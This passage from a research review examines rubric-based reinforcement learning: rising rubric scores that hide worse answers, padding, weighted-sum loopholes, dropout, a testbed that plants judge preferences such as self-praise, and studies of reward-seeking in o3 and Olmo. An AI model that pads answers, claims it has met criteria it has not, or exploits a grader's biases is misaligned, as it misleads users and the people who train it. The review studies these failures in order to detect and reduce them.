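Here $\pi$ is the policy's probability of giving answer $o$ to prompt $x$, and both logarithms are averaged over the answer's tokens. If the average is −0.9 with the rubric and −1.3 without it, the gap is −0.4. The gap moves towards zero as the policy learns to answer without the rubric as it would with it.

These answers make a good target because the policy can meet many criteria as soon as they are in its prompt. In medicine, the untrained model scored 0.75 by the panel's standard with the rubric in its prompt and 0.25 without it. In the weak-judge run, the score without the rubric never rose above 0.38 during training.

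In all four runs, the gap was closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. The training judge's score peaked at or near the end of every run, so it never indicated that training should stop. In the medical runs with the weak judge, stopping when the gap was closest to zero would have lost at most 0.13 per cent of the panel's score, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 per cent for stopping when the training judge's score peaked.

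The gap is measured against the rubric, so it can miss a decline in quality. If the rubric leaves out something important, the policy can move steadily towards the rubric while the answers get worse. A developer with an evolving rubric would also have to measure the gap against a fixed copy, since a new criterion changes the target.

### Better by the rubric, worse without it

In the second experiment, Mahmoud and colleagues tested for that problem by comparing answers to 500 prompts from the original model and the medical policy trained with the strong judge. The panel of three models preferred the trained policy on 85.8 per cent of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4 per cent when it judged without them.

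They also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without the rubrics.

| Quality | Original model | Trained policy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The average answer grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. Longer answers contained more claims and therefore more false ones. Among answers to the same prompt, those that met more of the criteria asking for content contained more false claims, but not a higher proportion of them. The policy seems to have made more claims without each one becoming less likely to be true.

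The judges without rubrics still had instructions, which may have favoured the original model. They had to count false claims and score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. This is a sensible standard for medical advice, but it targets the fault that Mahmoud and colleagues suspected. No doctors or patients compared the answers.

On HealthBench prompts, the overall rating fell by only 0.24. A better training judge also reduced the decline, by roughly half in medicine and from 1.65 points to 0.31 in science. Even with the better judge, the policy trained on science won only 37.6 per cent of comparisons.

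### Specific about what to include

Nearly half of the rubrics' weight was on specific assertions, such as the claim that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy. These criteria are narrow and concrete, but they cover only what an answer should include.

Mahmoud and colleagues had a model sort 12,956 criteria from 500 medical prompts. Criteria that reward the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of writing, accounted for 90.2 per cent of the weight. Criteria about the absence of errors or unwanted content accounted for 8.6 per cent. During training, the weighted share of presence criteria that answers met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 per cent, while the share for absence criteria fell from 51.6 to 49.6 per cent.

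The easiest criteria improved most. Safety disclaimers, which a policy can add to almost any medical answer, rose from 25.6 to 60.4 per cent, while specific assertions, which require knowledge, rose from 21.1 to 33.7 per cent.

A rubric writer can list the facts that belong in an answer about aspirin, but not every way the answer could mislead or ramble. Making the existing criteria more concrete does not fix this. If "explains the risks" becomes a list of eight risks, the rubric rewards the policy for covering each one but still does not penalise it for writing too much.

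This explanation fits the results, but the evidence for it is correlational. The decline was smaller on HealthBench, where absence criteria carry 22.5 per cent of the weight. We would expect this if the imbalance caused the decline, but HealthBench also differs in other ways. Mahmoud and colleagues did not test the explanation by training a policy on rebalanced rubrics.

### Whether the sum is to blame

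*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) finds the same reversal and traces much of it to the weighted sum, in which easy criteria can make up for missing a more important one. Suppose a rubric for "My baby has a fever" has five criteria worth one point each. Three concern urgency: asking the baby's age, saying that a fever under three months needs urgent care, and naming other danger signs. The other two concern fluids and light clothing.

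Answer A meets every criterion except the one about babies under three months and scores 0.8. Answer B meets all three urgency criteria but neither of the others, and scores 0.6. The remedy, ProRubric, divides the criteria into two to five groups and awards a group's points only if the answer meets all of its criteria. Answer A then loses all three urgency points and scores 0.4, while B stays at 0.6. Each group also has a failure condition, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the group's points whatever else the answer contains.

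The main experiments trained Qwen3-4B three times with each kind of reward. "Coverage" is the score on HealthBench's detailed rubrics. "Appropriateness" is the score on separate criteria that physicians had agreed on, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave both scores, and a different model judged the answers during training.

| Reward in medical training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
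|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, response limit halved | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one mark for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Shorter answers and new weights hardly helped, but all three alternatives to summing the criteria scores did. The simplest, a single score for the whole list of criteria, did as well as ProRubric and was also the variant that worked best for Gunjal and colleagues. In science, however, combining the same criteria differently recovered at most 3.2 points, while ProRubric's rewritten groups of criteria recovered 7.5.

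Summing the points explains only part of the harm. ProRubric recovered 10.8 of the 28.1 points lost in medicine, so missing criteria, the explanation Mahmoud and colleagues give, could account for much of the rest. ProRubric still adds up points across groups, so extra material still raises the score, and its answers were about three times as long as the original model's. Grouping also requires the judge to check several things in one verdict, so a weak judge could accept a criterion that is only partly met, which would reduce the benefit.

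The reversal also depends on the field. After training with the weighted sum, appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. Two judges without rubrics both preferred the untrained model in medicine and the trained one in writing. In science, one judge preferred the untrained model in 1 per cent of comparisons and the other in 90 per cent, so judging without a rubric is not a neutral measure of quality either.

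### Dropping criteria at random

A criterion that counts at every step is easy to exploit. If a tidy bulleted summary always satisfies "well organised", the policy learns to open every answer with one. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) ignores a random part of each rubric at each step, so such habits earn reward less reliably. It scores all the rollouts in a group on the same remaining criteria to keep their scores comparable, and it always keeps at least three criteria.

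On average, dropout doesn't change the direction of the advantages before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. It mainly adds noise, and it adds the most to answers whose advantage depends on a single heavily weighted criterion. Yang and colleagues offer this only as an intuition for why dropout might work.

They trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, mark answers to two outside benchmarks every 20 steps. The table gives the stronger model's marks.

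| Criteria dropped | HealthBench Hard, best | HealthBench Hard, steps 400–600 | ResearchQA, best | ResearchQA, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. On ResearchQA, the score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped. Peak scores were nearly the same with and without dropout, so a developer who stopped training at the peak would gain little from it. Across three model sizes, dropout raised scores late in training by at most 3 points in medicine and 7 in science, and the smallest model gained nothing in medicine when half the criteria were dropped. Each setting was run only once.

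Near-duplicate criteria weaken dropout, because when one is dropped, the other can still reward the same habit. Dropping similar criteria together improved the results at every model size. When training instead gave more weight to the criteria that best separated the current answers, the policy averaged 27.0 on HealthBench Hard, lower than with no intervention. Yang and colleagues suspect that this weighting concentrates training on the criteria the policy is learning to game. If so, evolving rubrics whose criteria are chosen for how well they separate answers carry a similar risk.

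Dropout and evolving rubrics both change the criteria from step to step, but dropout adds no new ones. Dropout would therefore be a useful control, since the benefit of an evolving rubric might come partly from the change itself rather than from the content of the new criteria.

### When the judge has a hidden preference

It is hard to tell which of an ordinary judge's preferences a policy has exploited. Wang, Hao and colleagues built a testbed called CHERRL in which the preference is known (*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). One judge scores the answer against the rubric, and a second adds 0.5 if the answer has a chosen feature, such as particular words, a blessing, a fixed format or self-praise. The policy, Qwen3-4B, learns from the total, while the researchers track the two parts separately.

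They tested four features on each of two datasets, HealthBench and VerInstruct, which tests how well a model follows instructions. Hacking appeared in six of the eight settings. In the table, an odds ratio above 1 means that the feature was more common in answers that scored well on the rubric during the first 60 steps.

| Feature | Dataset | Odds ratio | Step at which hacking began |
|---|---|---|---|
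| Blessings | HealthBench | 1.02 | 68 |
| Particular words | HealthBench | 0.91 | 91 |
| Particular words | VerInstruct | 1.09 | 116 |
| Fixed format | VerInstruct | 0.86 | 301 |
| Self-praise | HealthBench | 0.57 | 460 |
| Self-praise | VerInstruct | 0.53 | 478 |

Within each dataset, hacking began earlier when the feature tended to appear in good answers. This pattern comes from only six runs, but it has a plausible explanation. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a simple simulation in which the reward depends only on quality. A trait that the reward ignores still spreads if it tends to accompany quality, but it cannot spread if no answer has it. Wang and colleagues likewise suspect that two of the settings had no hacking because the features were so rare.

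A feature that appears late can still do the most damage. Training on HealthBench raised the policy's score from 42.8 to 47.4 without any bonus, but lowered it to 36.1 with the bonus for self-praise. Self-praise also arises without a planted preference for it. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), one policy's answers increasingly included claims that they satisfied the rubric, even when the requested derivation or explanation was missing. By step 600, all eight rollouts received full rubric marks in 41.2 per cent of groups.

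Hacking can spread quickly once it starts. In five of the six settings, the feature became at least 40 per cent more common within 100 steps. A developer who reviews the rubric every few hundred steps could miss most of this. Wang and colleagues built an agent that looks for hacking in the training logs, without access to the separate scores. Its best version's estimate of when hacking started was off by 20 steps on average, which is soon enough to prompt a review.

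### What an evolving rubric might change

Mahmoud and colleagues used static rubrics and suggest updating them online as a natural next step. No direct test of this appears to have been published by early December 2026. Rezaei and colleagues' results come close, because AlpacaEval's judge compares answers without seeing the training rubrics, and it preferred the policy trained with new criteria. But it also preferred the policy trained with static rubrics to the original model, so static rubrics had not caused a reversal that new criteria could repair.

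Some expect new criteria to close the gaps. A rubric generator that is given the policy's answers can detect padding or false claims and add criteria that penalise them, as RLER's does. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes this as closing loopholes as the policy finds them.

The new criteria would need enough weight to offset the points gained by padding. In Mahmoud and colleagues' strong-judge medical run, meeting more presence criteria raised the rubric score by about 13 points out of 100. If most of that came from padding, the long answer would still score well above a shorter one after a 5-point penalty for padding. A failure clause would be harder to outweigh. The new criteria would also have to be added early, because in a rerun of the weighted-sum experiment in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within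 the first 50 steps.

The opposite expectation is that a changing rubric teaches the policy to please whoever grades it. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make some traits more common during reinforcement learning. The blog post *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to study one such trait, the tendency to reason about how to get reward instead of simply behaving in ways that earn it. It hypothesises that more varied training makes this reward-seeking more likely.

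Applying this to rubrics is an inference. Suppose listing side effects adds 0.3 to an answer's score whenever the rubric contains a certain criterion, while guessing what the judge likes adds 0.2 whatever the criteria are. If the rubric is static and contains the criterion, listing side effects raises the score more. If the rubric changes so that it contains the criterion only half the time, listing side effects adds just 0.15 on average, and guessing raises the score more.

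Answering the question well also scores highly under many different criteria, which is why Yang and colleagues expect dropout to help. The same reasoning supports both the hope that varying the criteria will improve answers and the fear that it will encourage hacks that work under many criteria. The outcome probably depends on the judge. If the judge consistently favours confident or flattering answers, it will still do so as the criteria change, and an evolving rubric could lead the model to exploit that bias instead of the criteria.

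Evidence that training produces reward-seeking at all is mixed, and it comes from work without evolving rubrics. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), by researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested four versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run. The researchers taught each version that its grader rewarded one thing while its users or developers wanted another, and later versions followed the grader more. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate this with the open model Olmo 3 and did not find the effect.

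A direct test could repeat the strong-judge medical run with a static rubric, a static rubric with dropout, and an evolving rubric. Doctors who had not seen the criteria would compare the answers, and a judge from another company would score them against a fixed rubric. If new criteria close the gaps, the evolving rubric should produce the best results on both measures. If the policy is learning to score well with its training judge, its training score should keep rising while the doctors' comparisons and the other judge's scores show little improvement.

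## Whether sharpened criteria work on new cases

New criteria improve a rubric only if they work on answers the rubric generator hasn't read. Researchers have tested this in four ways, and a method can pass one test while failing another.

| What changes | What success shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts, within the same kind of task | The criteria do not depend on a few examples | Whether they suit other subjects |
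| Domain | The generator has learned something general about judging answers | Whether training on its rubrics improves a policy |
| Policy | The criteria do not depend on one model's habits | Whether a policy can exploit them |
| Judge | Another model can apply the criteria | Whether people would apply them the same way |

A rubric shared by many prompts can transfer to new cases unchanged, but when each prompt has its own rubric, only the rubric generator or the method can transfer.

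### New prompts of the same kind

*SkillCoach* (Zhu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) sharpened rubrics for agents that use skills, which are written packages of instructions, scripts and checks for a particular job. The agent must find and follow the right skills in a library that also holds five unsuitable ones. Each family of tasks has its own rubric, which a model first writes from the task, the skills and a reference solution. In each later round, a judge applies the rubric to ten recorded attempts and another model proposes a small change. SkillCoach accepts the change only if it improves the rubric's results on attempts, usually five, that the proposing model has not seen.

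Two annotators then wrote their own reference rubrics for ten task families. Gemini 3.1 Pro used these to assess the first and final rubrics on 50 instances.

| Measure | First rubric | Evolved rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Human key points that the rubric covers | 71.56% | 83.70% |
| Accept-or-reject decisions that match the human reference | 82% | 96% |
| Requirements with no basis in the task | 2% | 0% |

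The ten families that Zhu and colleagues describe as held out were kept only from the agents they later trained. SkillCoach evolved a rubric for each of 28 families, including these ten. The figures therefore show that rubrics moved closer to a human standard on the tasks they had evolved on, but give little evidence about new tasks. The annotators and the generator also both worked from the reference solution, so some overlap was likely from the start.

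Many of the rubrics may hardly have changed. The 28 rubrics went through 94 rounds in total and at least three each, so at least 18 of them stopped after exactly three. SkillCoach ends a run after three rounds if it has rejected every change so far, although a run can also end for other reasons.

The training experiment is a better test of whether the rubrics work on new tasks. Zhu and colleagues used the rubrics to choose recorded attempts for two small agents to imitate, then tested the agents on the ten task families left out of their training, using a program to check the results.

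| Attempts the agent learned from | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 8% | 14% |
| Those that passed the program's check | 6% | 18% |
| Those that also scored at least 0.95 on the first rubric | 16% | 28% |
| Those that also scored at least 0.95 on the evolved rubric | 24% | 32% |

Filtering with the first rubric raised both agents' success rates by 10 percentage points. Evolving the rubric added another 8 points for the smaller agent (four more successes out of 50) and 4 points for the larger one (two more).

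In *GrowLoop*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2026) sharpened a single rubric for how human a chatbot sounds, so the criteria themselves can transfer to new cases. They began with 50 conversations, each with four possible replies, chosen because three experts had agreed on the grade for each reply. In each round, a judge scored these replies, and a model looked for the causes of the judge's disagreements with the experts and revised the rubric.

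The judge's agreement with the experts on quality rose from 65.4 to 86.6 per cent over ten rounds. But Lin and colleagues measured both figures on the same 133 replies that guided the revisions, and they stopped once agreement passed a target of 85 per cent. The rise shows that repeated revision can fit a rubric to those replies, but not how well the rubric works on new ones.

GrowLoop's final rubric was tested on 178 new conversations. The experts all agreed on about half of the replies, which gave 355 pairs to compare. With this rubric, the judge matched the experts' verdict (one reply better, the other better, or a tie) on 78 per cent of pairs, compared with 58 per cent for the best of nine other methods. On pairs with a clear winner, where a judge got half credit for calling a tie, the lead shrank to 87 per cent against 85, so most of the overall lead came from how the methods handle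 ties.

This is good evidence that the finished rubric works on new conversations. It does not show how much the ten rounds contributed, because Lin and colleagues did not run the first rubric on the same pairs. The new conversations also came from GrowLoop, which used the rubric to set their content and the original 50 as models of style, so they probably raise issues that the rubric already handles.

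Only one new conversation has been scored both before and after a revision. In an original case, a user kept rejecting the chatbot's attempts to engage, and the chatbot answered that it would stop and quietly keep the user company. The experts gave this reply a middling grade, but the judge gave it top marks because the criterion on length was whether the content was relevant to the topic. The revised criterion is whether the user wanted the content. Lin and colleagues then wrote a similar conversation in different words, and the revision corrected the judge's score there too. The revision is sensible, but they designed the new case to resemble the old one.

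Criteria tuned on a few cases can work much less well on new ones. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system in which one model rewrote the instructions of another, which judged code quality, to raise its score. After tuning on 15 folders of code, the judge gave the reference score for 80 per cent of them. With the same instructions, it gave the reference score for 51.9 per cent of the full set of 54 folders. If it still matched 12 of the original 15, it matched only 16 of the other 39, or 41 per cent. Part of the drop may come from the labels, since engineers had scored the original 15 folders and a model tuned to their scores had labelled the rest.

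Sharper wording did not improve agreement on the full set. Agreement started at 46.3 per cent and stayed between 42.6 and 46.3 per cent through four rounds of changes, which included tighter definitions and score limits for particular kinds of bug. The fifth change kept the criteria the same but made the judge write its reasons before its score, which raised agreement to 51.9 per cent.

Wahi also reports a more encouraging result, from a suite of 100 contract cases. Rewriting the agent's instructions raised its pass rate by 11.1 points on the 81 cases that guided the changes and by 10.5 points on the 19 held back. Wahi considers this the only result that supports a claim of generalisation. The support is weak because 10.5 points is two cases out of 19, and repeating a run without any changes could move the result by one case.

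### When a specific rule is overfitted

Wahi separates rules tied to the cases at hand from rules tied to the domain. A rule tied to the domain would still be correct if someone replaced every case. Wahi tried not to conclude that specific criteria are the problem, or that a rubric should avoid exact numbers, because some of the rules the system added were real professional standards with specific values.

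Wahi gives the example of a limit on contract length. The limit is sound if it comes from a published standard, but an identically worded limit is overfitted if a model inferred it from three failing contracts that happened to exceed it.

An invented case shows what the difference amounts to. A company's expert has reviewed five supplier contracts.

| Initial term | Renews automatically | Expert's verdict |
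|---|---|---|
| 12 months | no | accept |
| 20 months | no | accept |
| 30 months | yes | reject |
| 36 months | yes | reject |
| 48 months | yes | reject |

A rubric generator reads the verdicts and writes "Rejects any initial term over 24 months". This rule matches the verdicts on all five contracts. Any other limit from 20 to 29 months would also match them, as would a rule against automatic renewal. The next table applies the generator's rule to three new contracts and compares it with three policies the company might have.

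| New contract | Generator's rule | Policy: 24-month limit | Policy: 28-month limit | Policy: no automatic renewal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 months, no renewal | reject | reject | accept | accept |
| 22 months, renews | accept | accept | accept | reject |
| 40 months, renews | reject | reject | reject | reject |
| **Rule's correct verdicts** | | **3 of 3** | **2 of 3** | **1 of 3** |

If the policy does set a limit of 24 months, a lawyer copying it out would have written the same rule as the generator, and both would give the same verdict on every future contract. There is still more reason to trust the lawyer's rule, because it comes from the policy, while the generator's is one of many guesses that fit five contracts.

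A rule that began as a guess can be trusted later if someone confirms it independently. The insulin degludec criterion described earlier came from one of the policy's own answers, but a pharmacist could confirm the 56-day limit without reading any answers.

Testing on new cases exposes a bad guess only if the three policies disagree about those cases. All three would give the same verdict on a 10-month contract without renewal, and they would also agree on a 50-month contract with renewal. GrowLoop's main safeguard would not catch the bad guess either. It sets aside the case that prompted a revision and keeps the revision only if it still resolves other disagreements of the same type. The 24-month rule would pass this check because it also fits the two remaining rejected contracts.

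Fitting rules to cases can also remove good rules. In one of Wahi's systems, a contract that lacked mandatory tax clauses was labelled compliant because of a data error. The agent correctly flagged the omission, but this was counted as a mistake because it contradicted the label, and the model rewriting the instructions removed the tax rules. Checking those rules against tax law would have shown that they should be kept.

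Wahi has a model decide on each rule by reading the proposed text, but a model may be bad at this. In *Rubrics on Trial*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) had a model add one plausible but harmful criterion to each of 200 HealthBench rubrics, then asked DeepSeek-V4-Flash which version was better. It scored 40 per cent when it compared the rubric texts, which is worse than guessing, and 91 per cent when it compared answers written to follow each version.

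Yang and colleagues build their rubrics on this finding. They start with no criteria and test each proposed one on two pairs of answers. For the first pair, a model writes an answer that meets the criterion and then edits it so that it doesn't. For the second, the model writes the best answer it can without meeting the criterion and then edits that answer to meet it. They keep the criterion only if, in both pairs, a comparator prefers the answer that meets it.

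Suppose the prompt asks which of 21, 27, 29 and 33 is prime, and the proposed criterion requires at least two separate steps of reasoning. Removing the steps from a full answer leaves only "Answer: (C)", which loses to the original, so the first pair supports the criterion. A one-step answer fails the criterion but can still explain that 29 is the only option not divisible by 3. Splitting that explanation into two steps doesn't improve it, so the second pair ends in a tie and the criterion is dropped.

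Unlike most methods, this procedure creates new cases designed to challenge a criterion. But it would not settle the question about contracts, because a model cannot infer the company's policy by comparing two reviews of a 26-month contract.

### New domains

Li and colleagues trained the EvoLM rubric generator on general prompts, then tested it on questions from HealthBench and ResearchQA that call for long research reports. Several versions of DR Tulu wrote the reports. GPT-4.1 ranked them using the benchmarks' expert rubrics, and Qwen3-1.7B, the judge from EvoLM's training, ranked them using generated rubrics. The table shows how often the two rankings agreed on which of two reports was better. Guessing would give 50 per cent. "Clear gap" covers only pairs whose scores under the expert rubrics differed by more than 0.1 on HealthBench or 0.05 on ResearchQA.

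| Rubric generator | HealthBench | HealthBench, clear gap | ResearchQA | ResearchQA, clear gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoLM | 58.4% | 59.0% | 59.3% | 68.7% |
| Untrained Qwen3-8B | 53.0% | 55.0% | 57.2% | 59.0% |
| Prompted GPT-4.1 | 52.5% | 53.6% | 51.0% | 65.3% |

Training the generator improved accuracy on both benchmarks, which is a sign of transfer, but accuracy was still low. On HealthBench, EvoLM's rubrics led to the wrong order for 41 per cent of pairs whose expert scores were clearly apart. On ResearchQA, the gain over the untrained Qwen3-8B was only 2.1 points across all pairs. The training prompts included questions about scientific literature, so ResearchQA differed from them more in format than in subject.

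Across all pairs, GPT-4.1's rubrics did little better than guessing, although they reached 65.3 per cent on ResearchQA pairs with a clear gap. The low results may be due more to the judge than to the criteria. The judge, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, could struggle to apply GPT-4.1's criteria to a long report, whereas EvoLM's generator had learned to write for that judge. The test therefore shows that EvoLM's generator and judge work together in a new domain, but it cannot separate their effects.

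Other trained generators have transferred less well. Yang and colleagues tested three, including Rubric-ARM, on nine sets of answer pairs. On one set of chat questions, rubrics from all three judged 65 to 67 per cent of pairs correctly, against 63 per cent for rubrics that DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote in a single pass. On knowledge questions, they judged only 54 to 59 per cent correctly, against 68 per cent. The generators differ from DeepSeek-V4-Flash in more than their training, so the overall gap is weak evidence about the effect of training, but their better results on chat and worse results on knowledge suggest that they had learned what matters in chat.

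Yang and colleagues also tested whether policies trained with their own rubrics improve in a new domain. They trained three small policies on about 2,000 everyday prompts, each with a fixed rubric, and tested them on the medical conversations of HealthBench Hard. TICK and RocketEval write a checklist in one pass, while ChaseTail refines a rubric by comparing strong answers. The second column gives the rubrics' average accuracy at picking the better answer on the nine sets of pairs.

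| Rubrics used in training | Accuracy on answer pairs | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 25.1 | 29.0 | 35.7 |
| Single pass | 71.1 | 25.9 | 29.8 | 36.6 |
| TICK | 71.6 | 25.6 | 28.7 | 37.0 |
| RocketEval | 73.3 | 26.7 | 30.4 | 37.5 |
| ChaseTail | 76.0 | 26.9 | 31.7 | 37.1 |
| Rubrics on Trial | 79.2 | 27.5 | 31.8 | 37.7 |

Rubrics on Trial did best with every policy, but only by 0.2 to 0.6 points over the next best method. Each rubric belonged to one everyday prompt, so no medical criteria carried over from training. The policy carried over only a general tendency to write answers that score better on HealthBench.

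That standard may make the result look better than it is. Compared with the starting models, completeness rose by 3.3 to 5.4 points and accuracy by only 0.3 to 1.4. The medical policies that Mahmoud and colleagues trained also became more complete, but their answers grew longer and less accurate. Yang and colleagues did not have anyone compare the medical answers without a rubric, so they could have missed a similar decline.

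### New policies

Li and colleagues tested EvoLM's rubrics on other policies by freezing the rubric generator and using it to train two models it had not been used with before. Qwen3-4B averaged 65.2 on their twelve benchmarks, compared with 64.4 when GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics. Llama-3.1-8B, from a different model family, averaged 46.9, compared with 45.7 with GPT-4.1's rubrics.

Each lead depends on a single benchmark. Qwen3-4B scored 7.8 points higher with EvoLM's rubrics on HumanEval+, a coding test, and without that test its lead shrinks to 0.1. Llama scored 12.6 points higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and without MMLU its lead is 0.2. The two models also gained on different benchmarks. On HumanEval+, Llama scored 8.6 points lower with EvoLM's rubrics than with GPT-4.1's. On AlpacaEval's open-ended prompts, neither model gained, and Llama lost 4.2 points.

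The results show that a frozen generator can train an unfamiliar policy about as well as GPT-4.1 can, which is useful to a developer who doesn't want to pay for GPT-4.1. But they don't establish that the generator needed training, because Li and colleagues didn't try rubrics from an untrained Qwen3-8B on the new policies. In the main experiment, those rubrics had already done slightly better than GPT-4.1's.

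A policy also changes as it trains, so a generator that stops learning early must write criteria for policies it wasn't trained on. Li and colleagues tested this by training the generator on answers from the untrained Qwen3-8B, then freezing it while the policy learned. The policies averaged 68.0 and 68.3 with two versions of this method, compared with 69.3 when the generator kept learning. The difference is smaller than the 2.8-point variation from changing only the judge, so it is weak evidence that the criteria must change with the policy.

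Training a policy for every candidate rubric is expensive, and Yang and colleagues prove that in an idealised case it is unnecessary. They assume that training produces a policy $q$ that always meets the rubric and otherwise stays as close as possible to the starting policy $\pi$. Let $S$ be the set of answers to a prompt that meet every criterion. The distance from $\pi$, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, then splits into two parts:

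$$D(q \,\|\, \pi) = D\big(q \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid S)\big) - \log \pi(S)$$

The second part is the same for every such $q$. The first part is never negative, and it is zero only when $q$ equals $\pi(\cdot \mid S)$, the starting policy restricted to answers that meet the rubric. The trained policy must therefore be that restricted policy. Its quality is the average quality of the answers in $S$, which a developer can estimate before training. If 10 of 100 answers from the starting policy meet the rubric and 8 of those are good, the theorem predicts that 80 per cent will be good after training.

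The assumption rules out reward hacking because the good and bad answers that meet the rubric keep their original proportions in the restricted policy. Real training can favour whichever answers meet the criteria most easily or fool the judge most often, so the two bad answers could become the most common kind. Yang and colleagues extend the proof to policies that meet the rubric only sometimes, but the extension also keeps these proportions fixed.

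### New judges

Li and colleagues also gave the frozen generator's rubrics to judges it had not trained with. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with rubrics from the untrained Qwen3-8B. In RewardBench 2, the judge mostly picks the best of four answers, so guessing scores about 25 per cent. The middle column leaves out the one part of the benchmark, out of six, where questions have several correct answers. In JudgeBench, the judge chooses between two answers, one of which is objectively correct.

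| Judge | RewardBench 2 | RewardBench 2, five parts | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B (used in training) | +19.8 | +14.4 | +7.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | +22.7 | +14.9 | +15.7 |
| OLMo-3-7B | +3.4 | −0.9 | +1.1 |
| Mistral-7B | −1.4 | +0.8 | +11.1 |

The rubrics helped Qwen3-8B more than they helped the judge they had evolved with, so the generator learned more than the quirks of that one small model. But the generator itself started as Qwen3-8B. With judges from other model families, the effect on RewardBench 2 almost disappears without the questions that have several correct answers.

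On the full test, Mistral scored 30.1 per cent with the untrained model's rubrics and 28.7 per cent with EvoLM's. Both scores are close to guessing, so Mistral may have been unable to use either set of rubrics, and the small loss is not a sign of harm. On JudgeBench, its score rose from 24.6 to 35.7 per cent. Guessing between two answers would score 50 per cent, so Mistral probably often gave both answers the same mark, and did so less often with EvoLM's more concrete criteria.

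Training a rubric generator with several judges at once might make its criteria easier for any judge to apply. Li and colleagues tried this with five small judges and three different rewards. One rewarded the generator for the share of judges that preferred the right answer and for agreement among them. When OLMo-3-7B applied the resulting rubrics, this version beat the original generator on both benchmarks, raising the JudgeBench average from 40.2 to 46.2 per cent. The other two versions did worse than the original on both.

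Yang and colleagues' rubrics transferred more evenly. They beat single-pass rubrics in all 15 combinations of five judges and three benchmarks. On JudgeBench, the gain was 11.5 points with GPT-4.1-mini and 3.1 with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which had already done well with single-pass rubrics. These judges are much more capable than OLMo-3-7B or Mistral-7B, which may explain more of the difference from EvoLM's results than the criteria do.

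### Accuracy on fixed tests and value in training

Benchmarks such as RewardBench 2 can check a rubric without a training run, but Li and colleagues' results show that these benchmarks can be very misleading. Their comparison included Skywork-RM-V2, a reward model that uses no written criteria.

| Source of the reward | Accuracy on RewardBench 2 | Trained policy's average |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-RM-V2 | 86.4% | 59.7 |
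| Rubric-ARM | 56.1% | 67.5 |
| EvoLM | 46.0% | 69.3 |
| Prompted GPT-4.1 | 36.6% | 66.7 |
| Untrained Qwen3-8B | 26.2% | 67.5 |

The most accurate source produced by far the worst policy, and the least accurate produced a respectable one despite being barely better than guessing. Accuracy was also a poor predictor of policy quality when only the judge changed. Replacing a 0.6-billion-parameter judge with a 14-billion-parameter one raised EvoLM's accuracy from 22.1 to 67.6 per cent, but raised the policy's average only from 67.9 to 69.0. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, accuracy was 61.6 per cent, but the policy's average was 66.5, the lowest of the group.

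One reason is that training changes the mix of answers the judge sees, while a fixed test does not. Suppose a judge prefers the worse answer whenever that answer is padded, and is otherwise always right. If the worse answer is padded in 5 of 100 test pairs, the judge scores 95 per cent. A policy that learns from this judge will pad more and more of its answers. Once the worse answer is padded in half of the comparisons, the same judge is right only half the time.

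Li and colleagues' experiment is much stronger evidence that written criteria work better than a single learned score than that evolving criteria work better than static ones. Policies trained with rubrics from generators that never changed averaged between 66.7 and 68.3, far closer to EvoLM than to Skywork-RM-V2. Li and colleagues conclude more broadly that any fixed standard fails because it cannot adapt to the policy, but their results do not support this for rubrics.

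Fixed tests of accuracy on answer pairs may still help show which criteria are worth training on when the rubrics have the same format and judge. In the HealthBench Hard results above, the rubrics were all lists of equally weighted criteria, and the same judge applied them in training. For all three models, the most accurate kind of rubric produced the strongest trained policy and the two least accurate kinds produced the two weakest, although the policies differed by at most about 3 points.
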